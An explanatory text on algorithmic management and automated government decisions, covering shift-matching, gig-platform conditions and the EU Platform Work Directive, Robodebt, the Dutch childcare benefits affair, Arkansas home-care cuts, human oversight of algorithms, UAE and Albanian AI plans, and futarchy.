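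The result is stable, meaning that no worker would rather have a shift that went to someone with lower priority for it. When Ana asks why she isn't working evenings, the manager can give her a reason she can check. Economists later proved that a worker can't get a better shift by misreporting her ranking of the shifts.

The designer still has to decide whether workers apply for shifts or the program offers shifts to them. In the case with only Ana and Ben, suppose the employer gives priority for each shift to whoever costs less. If the workers apply, each gets the shift they want. If the program offers each shift to the cheaper worker first, Ana gets an offer only for the morning and Ben only for the evening, so they end up with the plan they dislike. Both results are stable. In 1998 the organisation that matches American medical graduates with hospitals switched from a method that favoured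 hospitals to one that favours applicants. The change affected only about one applicant in a thousand, so this choice can matter much less in a large market than it does for Ana and Ben.

Deferred acceptance gives each person a separate place, so it avoids the difficulty voting rules have in combining individual rankings into one decision for everyone. But workers can rank only the shifts on offer. If all three would rather have longer shifts and a four-day week, they have to raise it with the manager.

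### How many employers use such software

The widest survey of employers comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) draws on answers from mid-level managers at over 6,000 firms in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. The managers answered questions about 15 uses of software, including four for instructing workers (such as setting their schedules), seven for monitoring them and four for evaluating them.

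The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports that 90% of managers in the United States said their firm had at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. More than three-quarters of American managers reported ten or more of the 15 uses. European firms used software mainly to instruct (69%) and monitor (67%) workers, and less often to evaluate them (35%). Across all six countries, 14% of firms used it to sanction poor performance and 23% to reward good performance.

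These figures overstate how much software decides. The definition includes tools that only collect data about workers, and the tools don't have to use AI, so an electronic time clock could count. The survey also doesn't measure how many firms give their scheduling software any information about what workers want, so it can't distinguish a λ of zero from a λ of five.

Six in ten managers said the tools improved their decisions, partly by giving them more autonomy. The survey did not ask the workers they managed whether they had gained autonomy. Nearly two-thirds of the managers who used the tools had at least one concern about them. The most common, at 28%, was that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% said they could not follow the software's logic. When a worker contests her shifts, her manager may therefore be unable to explain them.

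Workers' wishes had some effect on whether firms adopted the software. Among firms without it, cost was the most common reason, and staff resistance came second in every country except the United States. Almost two-thirds of firms using the tools said they consulted workers or their representatives. It is harder to tell whether this changed anything, because the OECD relied only on managers' accounts and did not measure the effect of consultation.

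### Couriers, drivers and warehouse staff

Dispatch apps assign riders to orders throughout the day. Most platforms pay per delivery or ride, so they pay nothing for the time a rider spends waiting outside a restaurant. When more riders are waiting, one of them is also more likely to be near the next order and able to deliver it sooner. A program that minimises delivery time therefore does better when riders wait more. If the platform had to pay for waiting, the program would have to weigh the customer's time against the rider's.

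In research covering the United States and a dozen other countries, workers told the campaign group Human Rights Watch that they spent 30 to 50% of their working hours waiting without pay. A rider who earns £12 an hour while delivering and spends 40% of her shift waiting makes £7.20 an hour overall. Human Rights Watch's *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026) also cites a survey of more than 1,000 couriers in Paris and Bordeaux by French public research institutes and the medical charity Médecins du Monde. The couriers worked an average of 63 hours a week and earned less than €4 an hour after expenses.

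Drivers can in principle refuse a job, but *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that drivers told Human Rights Watch they accepted rides they thought unsafe because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. Acceptance of these rides is therefore not reliable evidence of what drivers want. In the group's survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said that an algorithm had shut them out of their account at least once. Nearly half of those workers, or roughly one in seven respondents, later proved to have done nothing wrong.

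Simet and Bacciarelli also describe a case in which software treated very different reasons for missing work as interchangeable. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that the delivery company Deliveroo had unlawfully penalised riders by cutting their access to shifts when they missed work, even if they were ill or on strike. A rider who overslept and a rider on strike could look the same in the attendance data. This made it harder for strikers to get shifts, and no manager had to decide to punish them.

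In warehouses, the pace of work matters as well as the assignment. Beth Gutelius and Sanjay Pinto surveyed 1,484 workers at Amazon's American warehouses for *Pain Points* (2023). Of these, 41% said they had been injured while working there, and 69% had taken unpaid time off in the previous month because of pain or exhaustion. Lifting boxes is hard on the body with or without software, so these figures don't measure how much of the harm comes from automated monitoring. But they suggest that a program counting only items per hour would miss harm to workers.

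Most of this evidence comes from campaigners or from workers who chose to answer, so it probably overrepresents people with bad experiences. It is good evidence that these practices exist and weaker evidence of how common they are.

### Why some workers like the apps

A rider can't choose which order the app sends her, but she can usually choose when to log in. Logging in makes her one of the workers in the assignment problem, and the program then sets her xᵢⱼ. For a student or a parent, choosing when to work may matter more than choosing which orders to deliver.

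Chen, Rossi, Chevalier and Oehlsen estimated what this choice was worth to Uber drivers in *The Value of Flexible Work* (2019). They used hourly records of when drivers worked to estimate the lowest pay each driver would have accepted at a given time, and counted anything earned above that as the driver's gain. Drivers gained more than twice as much as they would have under less flexible arrangements, because the pay they needed varied a lot from hour to hour. The study used Uber's data and had an author at the company, but the explanation is plausible, since a father may need far more money to drive at his children's bedtime than at noon.

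However, when Mas and Pallais offered applicants for American call-centre jobs a choice between different hours at different wages (*Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements*, 2017), most would not accept lower pay to set their own schedule. But the average applicant would give up 20% of her pay to avoid a schedule that the employer set at short notice. That is a large λ for an employer to leave out, and it applies most directly to rotas that software makes easy to change every week.

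These findings are compatible with the survey from Paris and Bordeaux. A courier who needs 63 hours a week to pay the rent has the same right to log off as a student earning pocket money, but can't afford to use it. The value of choosing one's hours therefore depends on pay and on what other work is available.

### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, is the main law on such software in Europe. It applies to companies that organise paid work through an app or website and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them, including in cleaning, care work and translation as well as deliveries and rides. It doesn't cover a supermarket that schedules Ana and Ben, although the OECD found algorithmic management in most firms in every country it surveyed except Japan.

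Under the directive, if a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that she is an employee, and the platform has to prove otherwise. For the software itself, it sets these main requirements:

- Platforms must tell workers which kinds of decision they automate, what the main parameters are and how much weight each has. They must do so by the first working day, before any change that affects working conditions, and whenever a worker asks.
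- A human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account. Platforms must also employ enough competent people to oversee the software, with authority to overrule it and protection from dismissal for doing so.
- Workers can ask for an explanation of any automated decision and for a review of it. The platform must answer a request for review within two weeks, correct a decision that infringed the worker's rights, and pay compensation if it can't.
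- Platforms must consult workers' representatives before introducing such systems or changing them substantially. If a platform has more than 250 workers in a country, it also pays for an expert to advise them.
- Platforms may not process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, collect data while they are off duty, or try to predict whether they will strike or join a union.

Under these rules, the Deliveroo riders would not have had to go to court to find out how much weight absences carried. They could also have learned that the program gave no weight to their wishes, but only by noticing that the list of parameters left them out. The directive doesn't require platforms to add them. Workers can argue for a higher λ during consultation, but the platform still sets its value. The requirement for a human decision also doesn't cover dispatch, so software can still assign orders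 and set the pay for each one on its own.

Even the human decision on suspensions could become a formality if one employee has hundreds of cases a day to approve. The directive's rules on staffing and authority address this risk. The share of decisions that staff overturn would be some evidence of whether the rules work, but a low share could mean either that the software is accurate or that nobody is checking it.

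The 27 member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Until a country does so, a courier there generally can't enforce the directive against a private company, because directives bind governments. By late November, Human Rights Watch had counted three states that had passed such a law and eight, including Germany, that had not published a draft. After the deadline, Stawiska's EUobserver report, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers* (2026), put the number of states with a law at four. 444.hu's Hungarian account of the report, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), names them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten others had finished consulting employers and unions or published a work plan.

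Some workers in the other 23 states are already protected. According to Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive*, Spain has presumed platform workers to be employees since 2021 and Belgium since 2023. 444.hu adds that Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive. Regulators can also use older laws. The Netherlands missed the directive's deadline, but its authorities had already fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for removing drivers through automated systems.

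Governments that act late risk fines too, though much smaller ones, judging by past cases. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for its delay over a directive protecting whistle-blowers. Human Rights Watch suspects that some governments are waiting, hoping the EU will weaken the platform rules as it did its corporate sustainability rules earlier in 2026. Employers' groups have already asked the European Commission to rewrite parts of the platform rules.

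## How automated administration pursues a target

Public agencies use much the same kinds of software as employers, but the law is meant to set their purpose. Suppose a parliament passes a law to support unemployed people. Ministers and managers then choose something to measure, such as the money paid to people who weren't entitled to it. Analysts write a rule or a scoring formula, and someone decides how large a discrepancy should trigger action. The agency sends a letter or stops a payment, and the person affected can appeal. Different people control each step, so the agency can end up pursuing an aim the parliament never chose.

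### Robodebt

The Australian scheme known as Robodebt ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover benefits the government thought it had overpaid. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), reconstructed how the scheme worked. The inquiry heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours, according to The New Daily (2023).

Under Australian law, a person's benefit for a fortnight depends on what she earned in that fortnight. Someone who works for the first half of the year and is unemployed for the second should get help in the second half, when she needs it.

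The scheme's target came from the budget. In late 2014, officials at the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, began work on a cheap way to find past overpayments, and a Cabinet committee approved it in March 2015 as a budget measure. Recovering real overpayments is lawful, but success was measured in money, and a false debt brings in as much as a real one if the person pays it. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) records the commissioner's surprise at how far public servants went to oblige ministers "on a quest for savings". The evidence before her was that welfare fraud was minuscule.

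The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the system's simple calculation. The system took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across the year's fortnights, and compared this average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the system inferred that the person had under-reported.

Suppose Maya earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing for the next 13. She reports this truthfully and draws the benefits she is entitled to. Her income for the year is A$26,000, so averaging assigns her A$1,000 in every fortnight.

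| | Actual income per fortnight | Averaged income per fortnight | On benefits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortnights 1 to 13 | A$2,000 | A$1,000 | No |
| Fortnights 14 to 26 | A$0 | A$1,000 | Yes |

Let A be her income for the year, r the income she reported for a given fortnight, and b(y) the benefit due to someone who earns y in a fortnight. The alleged debt is then

D = Σ max(0, b(r) − b(A/26)),

added up over the fortnights in which she drew benefits. To keep the numbers simple, suppose the full benefit is A$500 and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. Maya was due A$500 a fortnight, but someone earning A$1,000 would be due only A$50. The system therefore claims that she received A$450 too much in each of 13 fortnights, a debt of A$5,850, when she owes nothing.

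Averaging also understates what Maya earned while she was working, but she wasn't claiming benefits then, so this doesn't reduce the debt. The method is reliable only for people whose pay hardly changes over the year, and many people claim benefits because their pay has changed. According to figures by the social policy researcher Peter Whiteford, published by Austaxpolicy, more than 90% of recipients with variable incomes had periods when their income differed from their average by over A$100 a fortnight, and more than 80% had periods when the gap was over A$200.

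Officials had used averaging before, but rarely, and usually with the recipient's agreement, according to LSJ, an Australian law journal. Under Robodebt, the agency needed only a discrepancy to write to a recipient and ask her to prove that she had reported her income correctly. If she couldn't, it demanded repayment. This shifted the burden of proof from the agency to the recipient. The agency sent more than 20,000 notices a week. Some claims went back to 2010, so people needed payslips several years old. Anyone who had lost them, or never saw the letter, could end up with a debt.

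The agency could also add a penalty, on the assumption that anyone with an averaged debt must have failed to report a change in income. In a passage that Self-Employed Australia quotes, the royal commission called this "an extraordinary assumption". In the same passage, the commission noted that officials had already reviewed about 20,000 files with discrepancies for each year and had probably found most of the real overpayments in them. A forecast of savings based on the remaining discrepancies was therefore likely to be too high.

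People contested their debts. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in 2017 that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, and because the tribunal didn't publish such rulings, the decision helped almost nobody except the person who had brought the case. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, concluded the same year that the scheme complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation. Front-line staff, community lawyers and journalists also gave warnings, but BTW Media (2026) observes that a record of warnings protects nobody unless someone has the authority to stop the system.

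In 2019 a recipient named Deanna Amato took the government to the Federal Court, and the government conceded that it could not lawfully establish her debt by averaging alone. It stopped relying on averaging alone that November and later cancelled the debts. By then it had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) puts the net cost to the government at A$565 million, so the scheme did not even save money.

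Robodebt's system only matched records and divided annual income by 26. People chose that rule because they wanted savings, and some of them knew it had legal problems. The Department of Social Services had advised that averaging was unlawful, yet the proposal to Cabinet mentioned neither averaging nor the advice. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people it investigated had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues in 2015 and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four, and referred nobody for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence. Human purposes therefore shaped the scheme throughout, but they were not the claimants' purposes, and they conflicted with the law Parliament had passed.

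### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax office pays parents part of the cost of childcare in advance so that they can afford to work, and parents pay the rest. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020), a report by a committee of the Dutch parliament, describes how the tax office demanded a whole year's benefit back from parents who could not prove they had paid their full share.

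Suppose a year's childcare costs €10,000, of which the benefit covers €9,000, and a mother pays €800 of her €1,000 share. Together with the benefit, she has paid 98% of the cost, so a proportionate rule would entitle her to 98% of the benefit and ask her to repay €180. Under the tax office's rule, she would have had to repay all €9,000.

As in Australia, money was part of the target. Ministers wanted a tougher line after press reports of benefit fraud in 2013, and Amnesty International reports in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the tax office's anti-fraud work had to recover at least as much as it cost. The tax office used a model to give each application a risk score, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that one of the model's risk indicators was whether an applicant had Dutch nationality, and judged this use unlawful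 and discriminatory.

The model determined which parents came under suspicion, but the ruinous repayments came from how officials interpreted the law. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld that interpretation until October 2019. A fairer model would have changed which parents the tax office checked, but a parent who was €200 short would still have had to repay everything. The committee therefore blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax office. The government resigned in January 2021, and the authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

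### Home care in Arkansas

Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of help disabled people would get with tasks such as dressing and bathing. Nurses had set the hours for about 17 years, according to the case summary by midpage (2017). Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, by the lawyers who sued the state, says that from 2013 a nurse asked each person more than 280 questions and then decided on the hours. From 2016 the nurse asked the same questions, but an algorithm used the answers to put the person in one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours. The state admitted in court documents that it had lost the data it had used to set the hours for each group.

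The programme's legal purpose was to help people live at home instead of in an institution, but its target was consistency. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court ordered information*, the federal agency that helps fund the programme approved it on the understanding that the state would allocate hours with "an objective tool". Consistency is a reasonable aim, since different nurses could give two people with the same needs different hours. But a fixed number of hours for each group also prevents a nurse from adding more when someone's daughter has moved away or when someone has a condition the designers didn't consider. Colin Lecher reported in *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (2018) that an error in how the software handled cerebral palsy affected hundreds of people, mostly by reducing their hours.

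The people who sued alleged that the change had cut their hours of care by an average of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. A cut of that size would reduce 56 hours of care a week to about 32. In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that stopped the state from applying the new rule to them.

The case depended largely on whether the state had properly told the public about the new method before adopting it. The notice of the rule had not specifically mentioned the algorithm, so people who might have objected had no reason to. A lower court later banned the method permanently. The state then adopted a new rule, and the lower court lifted the ban once satisfied that the state had followed the correct procedure, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). The lawsuit therefore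 secured a chance to comment on the method, but not a right to have a nurse decide. Arkansas Online reports that Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who brought the case, argued that the state could simply have given nurses their discretion back.

### What front-line staff add

The American political scientist Michael Lipsky explained why the nurses' role mattered in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). He studied public employees who deal with people directly, such as teachers, police officers and welfare workers. They have more cases than they have time for, their instructions are vague or contradictory, and many situations are too complicated for any rule. They therefore have to use their own judgement, and they develop routines to cope with the work. Lipsky argued that these judgements together are in effect the government's policy, even where they differ from the written law.

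This discretion lets staff consider wants that no form records. A welfare worker who meets Maya can learn that she lost her job in January and see why the average is wrong. Staff can also tell their managers when a rule isn't working. The royal commission recommended "genuine and receptive consultation" with front-line staff when the agency designs new programmes, and better ways for them to report problems.

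*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), by Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, examines student grants and traffic fines in the Netherlands, where software had taken over nearly all individual decisions. Discretion had moved to the people who designed the systems and turned the law into code. Those people never meet a claimant, and one of their choices can affect hundreds of thousands of cases. The official who divided Maya's income by 26 had more influence over her than any welfare worker.

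Lipsky recognised that staff can use discretion to favour people they like, or to deal with easy cases first and neglect hard ones. In 2015 Ariel White, Noah Nathan and Julie Faller published an experiment in which they emailed American election officials questions about voting. The officials were less likely to answer if the sender had a Latino name. Software that sent everyone the same answer would have treated these senders better. Preventing such discrimination is the best argument for the impersonal rules that Weber described.

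However, a rule protects people from favouritism only if it depends on the right facts. Robodebt's rule treated everyone with the same annual income and the same reports alike, but it ignored when they had earned the money. The Dutch risk model applied the same formula to every applicant, but it still discriminated because the formula included nationality. An agency could combine the advantages of rules and discretion by letting a nurse depart from the standard number of hours if she records her reasons. A supervisor could then check whether she makes exceptions mainly for people she likes.

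### Whether human reviewers correct the software

Many laws rely on a human reviewer to catch the software's mistakes. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. Reviewers often defer to wrong advice, and when they do overrule the software, they are often mistaken. He also warned that a nominal reviewer can make a bad system look acceptable and take the blame when it fails. He proposed requiring agencies to show that oversight works before they rely on it.

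Later experiments support part of this. Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues (2024) asked 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. The participants were as likely to follow advice from a system that discriminated as from a fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In interviews, participants said they had put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

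Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, to test whether people trust software too much. Participants did not follow an algorithm's advice any more readily than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, members of the public followed advice more often when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic minority, whether it came from an algorithm or a human. The civil servants did not show this pattern, possibly because the childcare benefits affair had just been in the news. If so, reviewers may become more careful after a scandal, though the experiment can't show how long that lasts.

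Evidence from real cases is more encouraging. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied staff at a child-abuse hotline in Pennsylvania who saw a computer-generated risk score for each call. A technical fault made some scores wrong, and staff were less likely to follow those than the correct ones. They didn't know about the fault, but they had heard the caller and could look up the family's records. The Dutch officials who reviewed high-risk applications had much less information because, according to Amnesty International, nobody told them why the model had given an application a high score.

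A reviewer with good information still needs the authority to act on it. Australia's government uses an Integrated Assessment Tool to decide how much home care older people get. Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, reports a warning from the Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research group, that the tool often underestimates people's needs and that the assessors who meet them aren't allowed to correct it. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) says Australia's disability insurance agency plans a similar system for its support packages. Under the review process the article describes, even a tribunal can only order a new assessment, and the system then decides again. Such an appeal can correct wrong answers on a form, but it can't change a formula that gives accurate answers too little weight.

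### What courts and inquiries changed

Defenders of automated administration can point out that none of the three schemes survived in its original form. Courts and inquiries could also examine a uniform automated rule more easily than separate misconduct by many officials. Because Robodebt applied the same rule to everyone, one concession in court undermined hundreds of thousands of debts at once. If thousands of welfare workers had each made their own mistakes, someone would have had to examine every file.

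But the corrections came late. Robodebt ran for more than four years, and AIhub attributes its end to recipients and their advocates, who had to fight for years over something better oversight would have prevented. Someone billed A$300 may find it easier to pay than to argue, even if she doesn't owe it. The people who sued in Arkansas had free lawyers. How well a court protects what people want therefore depends on whether anyone can afford to bring a case, and on whether the result also applies to people who didn't sue.

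The royal commission recommended that Australia consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear path to review, explanations in plain language and published algorithms. It also recommended a body to audit such systems. More than three years later, the government had not said when it would publish a draft law, although its public consultation had ended in January 2025. Kate Chaney, a member of parliament, introduced a bill in September 2026 that would require agencies to tell people when a system has made a decision about them, explain the basis for it and guarantee a right to review. Parliament was still considering the bill in November.

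Carney, who ruled against averaging in 2017, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice After the Robodebt Royal Commission* that reforms of this kind give individuals more protection but do little about the structural causes of such schemes. If ministers still want savings from people who claim benefits, an agency can explain its algorithm clearly, offer a review and still choose a harsh target.

### The United Arab Emirates and Albania

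The United Arab Emirates has set a target for automation itself. On 23 April 2026 its Cabinet announced that, within two years, half of government services would run on AI agents, which are systems that pursue goals and act with limited supervision. In the announcement, quoted in The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* (2026), the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, wrote that AI "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time". He added that government performance would be measured by "speed of adoption, quality of implementation and mastery of AI".

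An official who suspends an AI agent because it rejects valid applications would do worse on speed of adoption, though she might do better on quality of implementation, depending on how the government defines it. Sheikh Mohammed also promised that "people come first", and the plan includes regular assessments of performance and impact. But residents did not vote on the target, and most are foreign nationals who cannot vote in the UAE.

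The 50% figure is also a poor measure of how much AI will decide. A government with 100 services could reach it by automating the 50 simplest, such as reprinting certificates, and leave every difficult decision to people. Mohamed Roushdy, an information technology executive interviewed in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, thinks the target is achievable if it includes services that AI only assists, but that problems of trust and accountability still limit fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

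Most of what the UAE government has announced since April is preparation. The Media Line's *UAE Moves To Put AI Agents at the Center of Government* describes a retreat for more than 400 ministers and senior officials at which the government presented its first agents. *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) reports that more than 100 federal officials attended an August workshop on using AI in strategy and policy. Its motto, "Human leads, AI enables", sounds more cautious than the April announcement. In November the Cabinet approved a strategy and a shared platform called FedAI, on which ministries can build and run agents. Faisal (2026), in *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*, lists Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud among its first 17 partners. The deadline is April 2028, so it is too early to know what the agents will be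 allowed to decide.

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI-generated character called Diella as minister for public procurement. Diella had started as a virtual assistant on the government's website. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, Rama said Diella would manage and award all public tenders, making them completely free of corruption. The government gave no details of how people would supervise it.

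In practice, Diella seems to decide much less. *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?*, from MIR Online, notes that the government would not delegate procurement to Diella alone. *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, an undated notice from the government's Media and Information Agency, reports that the economy minister aimed to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year, which suggests that Diella was not yet awarding contracts. In November 2026 the government launched a new system of centralised procurement, which Diella presented in a video message. Rama also announced a second AI system, Gjoni, for a range of procurement processes. Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created* describes Diella's role as overseeing and administering procedures.

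Diella has appeal in a country where officials have long steered contracts to their friends, because software has no personal ties. But an official can still write a tender that only one company can win, and a program that applies the criteria correctly will then choose that company. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. According to 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, which relays a report by a network of investigative journalists, the agency that created Diella is under investigation over rigged tenders. An investigation doesn't establish guilt, but it is a reason bidders might want more than Rama's word that the system is incorruptible. He now promises that anyone with concerns will be able to check the whole process by hand, page by page.

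## Choosing policy by forecast

The officials who designed Robodebt chose both its target and its method, and claimants had no say over either. In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson proposed separating the two choices under a form of government he calls futarchy. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare and oversee how statisticians calculate it, and betting markets would select the policies expected to raise it.

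Hanson thinks democracies adopt bad policies largely because they fail to use information that somebody already has. Voters have little reason to study tariffs, and governments often consult experts only to justify what they have already decided. A betting market pays people for being right. He cites studies in which betting markets beat opinion polls on American presidential elections in 451 of 596 comparisons, and beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales in six of eight cases. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he said he wanted to change how democracy gathers information but not how it weighs people's values.

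### How the bets work

Suppose a city is deciding whether to run a night bus to an outlying estate. Its representatives have agreed on a welfare measure, W, which runs from 0 to 1 and which statisticians will publish in five years. Traders can buy contracts that pay £100 × W in either of two markets. Trades in the first market stand only if the city introduces the bus (policy N), and trades in the second stand only if it keeps the present timetable (Q). If a market's condition fails, it cancels all trades and refunds the traders.

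A price of £62 in the bus market and £60 in the timetable market means that traders, taken together, expect W to be 0.62 with the bus and 0.60 without it. Futarchy's basic rule is to adopt a policy when

E[W | N] > E[W | Q],

where E[W | N] is the expected value of W if the city adopts N. Here the city introduces the bus and the timetable market refunds its traders. If W turns out to be 0.65, someone who bought a bus contract at £62 receives £65.

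A nurse who knows that the hospital can't fill its late shifts because staff have no way home could profit by buying bus contracts, which would push up the price. She would make the same bet even if she disliked the estate. A resident who badly wants the bus but doubts that it will raise W can expect to lose money by betting on it. Prices are meant to reflect traders' beliefs, not their desires, so the public's desires enter when voters and their representatives choose W. In *Futarchy*, Hanson expects anything from "an extreme socialism to an extreme minarchy" (a state that does almost nothing), depending on that choice.

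### What goes into the measure

Hanson's simplest candidate for W is a long-run average of the square root of GDP, with later years counting for slightly less. A variant adds up the square roots of different groups' output, which gives more weight to gains by poorer groups. If the city centre produces 100 and the estate 25, the total is √100 + √25 = 15. The total rises to 16 if the centre produces 21 more or if the estate produces 11 more. Representatives could change this trade-off by weighting the groups differently, and could add lifespan, leisure, happiness or the environment to the measure.

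Whatever they leave out has no effect on the decision unless it affects something they included. If the estate's residents want to remain part of the town, and W counts only output and lifespan, traders have no reason to consider that wish. They would approve closing the estate's only bus route if the savings raised output elsewhere. People have set the goal through representatives they can remove, but the decision isn't responsive to a want that the goal omits.

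Hanson replies that representatives can include things in W that are hard to measure. Paying teachers by test results may lead them to neglect everything else, so a flat salary can work better. He argues that betting markets don't have this problem, because traders don't mind risk much and their hidden effort doesn't affect the outcome, so even a noisy measure can go into W. For example, several independent commissions could rank city centres by beauty and comfort, and W could include the median ranking.

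This answers the objection for traders, but people also have to write the proposals. Hanson suggests one possible set of rules, in which each proposal carries a $100,000 fee and the government pays back ten times that amount if the market approves it. A consultant could earn that reward by finding a policy that raises W without making anyone better off, much as the bus program lowered its average by losing passengers. Hanson accepts that traders would approve policies that increase the error in W as readily as policies that increase real welfare. He considers the problem manageable because businesses already face it when they pay managers by results.

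As a safeguard, he also proposes a further market to estimate the policy's effect on welfare as representatives will define it a year later. A clearly bad estimate could block the policy. The estate's residents could then save their bus if traders expected the representatives to add community ties to W within the year. They would still need political influence, but they could use it before the route closed.

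A single bus route is too small to change a measure of national welfare by a detectable amount. Hanson proposes that the national markets approve general policies that hand such decisions to local markets with local measures. The city's voters would then have to agree on their own W, and combining their conflicting views is a problem under any voting rule.

The economist Tyler Cowen has objected that values and beliefs are not easy to separate. People often learn what they want by seeing what a policy does. A resident may vote for a welfare measure based on average income and realise only when the library closes that she cared more about having somewhere to go. Representatives can revise W after such discoveries, and Hanson expects them to build it up gradually by comparing the policies that would follow from different versions. Futarchy therefore depends on the public continuing to argue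 about particular policies, even though people no longer vote on them.

### MetaDAO and token prices

MetaDAO, an organisation on the Solana blockchain, has made decisions by a form of futarchy since late 2023. It issues a tradable digital token, somewhat like a share. For each proposal, traders buy and sell the token in two markets, one for if the proposal passes and one for if it fails. The average prices over the trading period decide the result, and trades in the losing market are reversed.

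In this design the token's price replaces W, so nobody votes on values. Hanson proposed something similar for companies, using markets in a firm's shares to decide whether to dismiss its chief executive. The design makes sense if everyone affected holds tokens and mainly wants them to gain value. But people who use a product or work on it without owning tokens count only as far as they affect the price. If a city ran its buses this way, with a tradable token in the bus company, the estate's residents would influence decisions only as customers.

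MetaDAO's record shows that such a system can operate with real money. It is much harder to tell whether the markets led to good decisions. If the token rises after a proposal passes, a rise in the whole cryptocurrency market may be the cause, and nobody can observe what the price would have been if the proposal had failed.

### Two coins

A more basic objection is that, even when traders are honest and well informed, prices reflect what a decision would reveal as well as what it would cause. In an example of Hanson's, a company's board knows more than the traders do. If the board dismisses the chief executive, traders may infer that it has seen bad news. The share price conditional on dismissal may then be lower than the price conditional on keeping him, even if the traders' own information suggests that the company would be better off without him.

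The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight reduced the problem to a choice between two coins. Hanson's *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* describes the version that Bolton Bailey ran as a market on Manifold, a prediction-market site. Coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads on any flip. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. Traders buy contracts on each coin that pay $1 if it lands heads. Twenty-four hours before the markets close, Bailey reveals which kind of coin B is, then flips whichever coin has the higher price at closing and refunds everyone who traded on the other.

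Before the announcement, A is the slightly better choice, with a 60% chance of heads against 59% for B. Yet a trader should be willing to pay far more than 59 cents for a B contract. If she buys one at 90 cents and B always lands heads, its price rises to nearly $1, Bailey flips it, and she makes 10 cents. If B always lands tails, its price collapses, Bailey flips A instead, and she gets her 90 cents back. Since she can't lose money, any price below $1 is worth paying. In Bailey's market, the price of B reached about 90 cents.

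The price would be lower if traders thought the wrong coin might win. Let α be the chance of this, whichever kind of coin B is. The fair price of a B contract is then

U = 0.59(1 − α) / [0.59(1 − α) + 0.41α].

If α is zero, the price is $1. If α is 14%, the price is about 90 cents, so doubts of that size could explain the price in Bailey's market, although traders may also have stopped at 90 cents because the remaining profit was too small to pursue. If α is 50%, the choice of coin is unrelated to B's type, and the price is exactly 59 cents.

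### Price, information, decision

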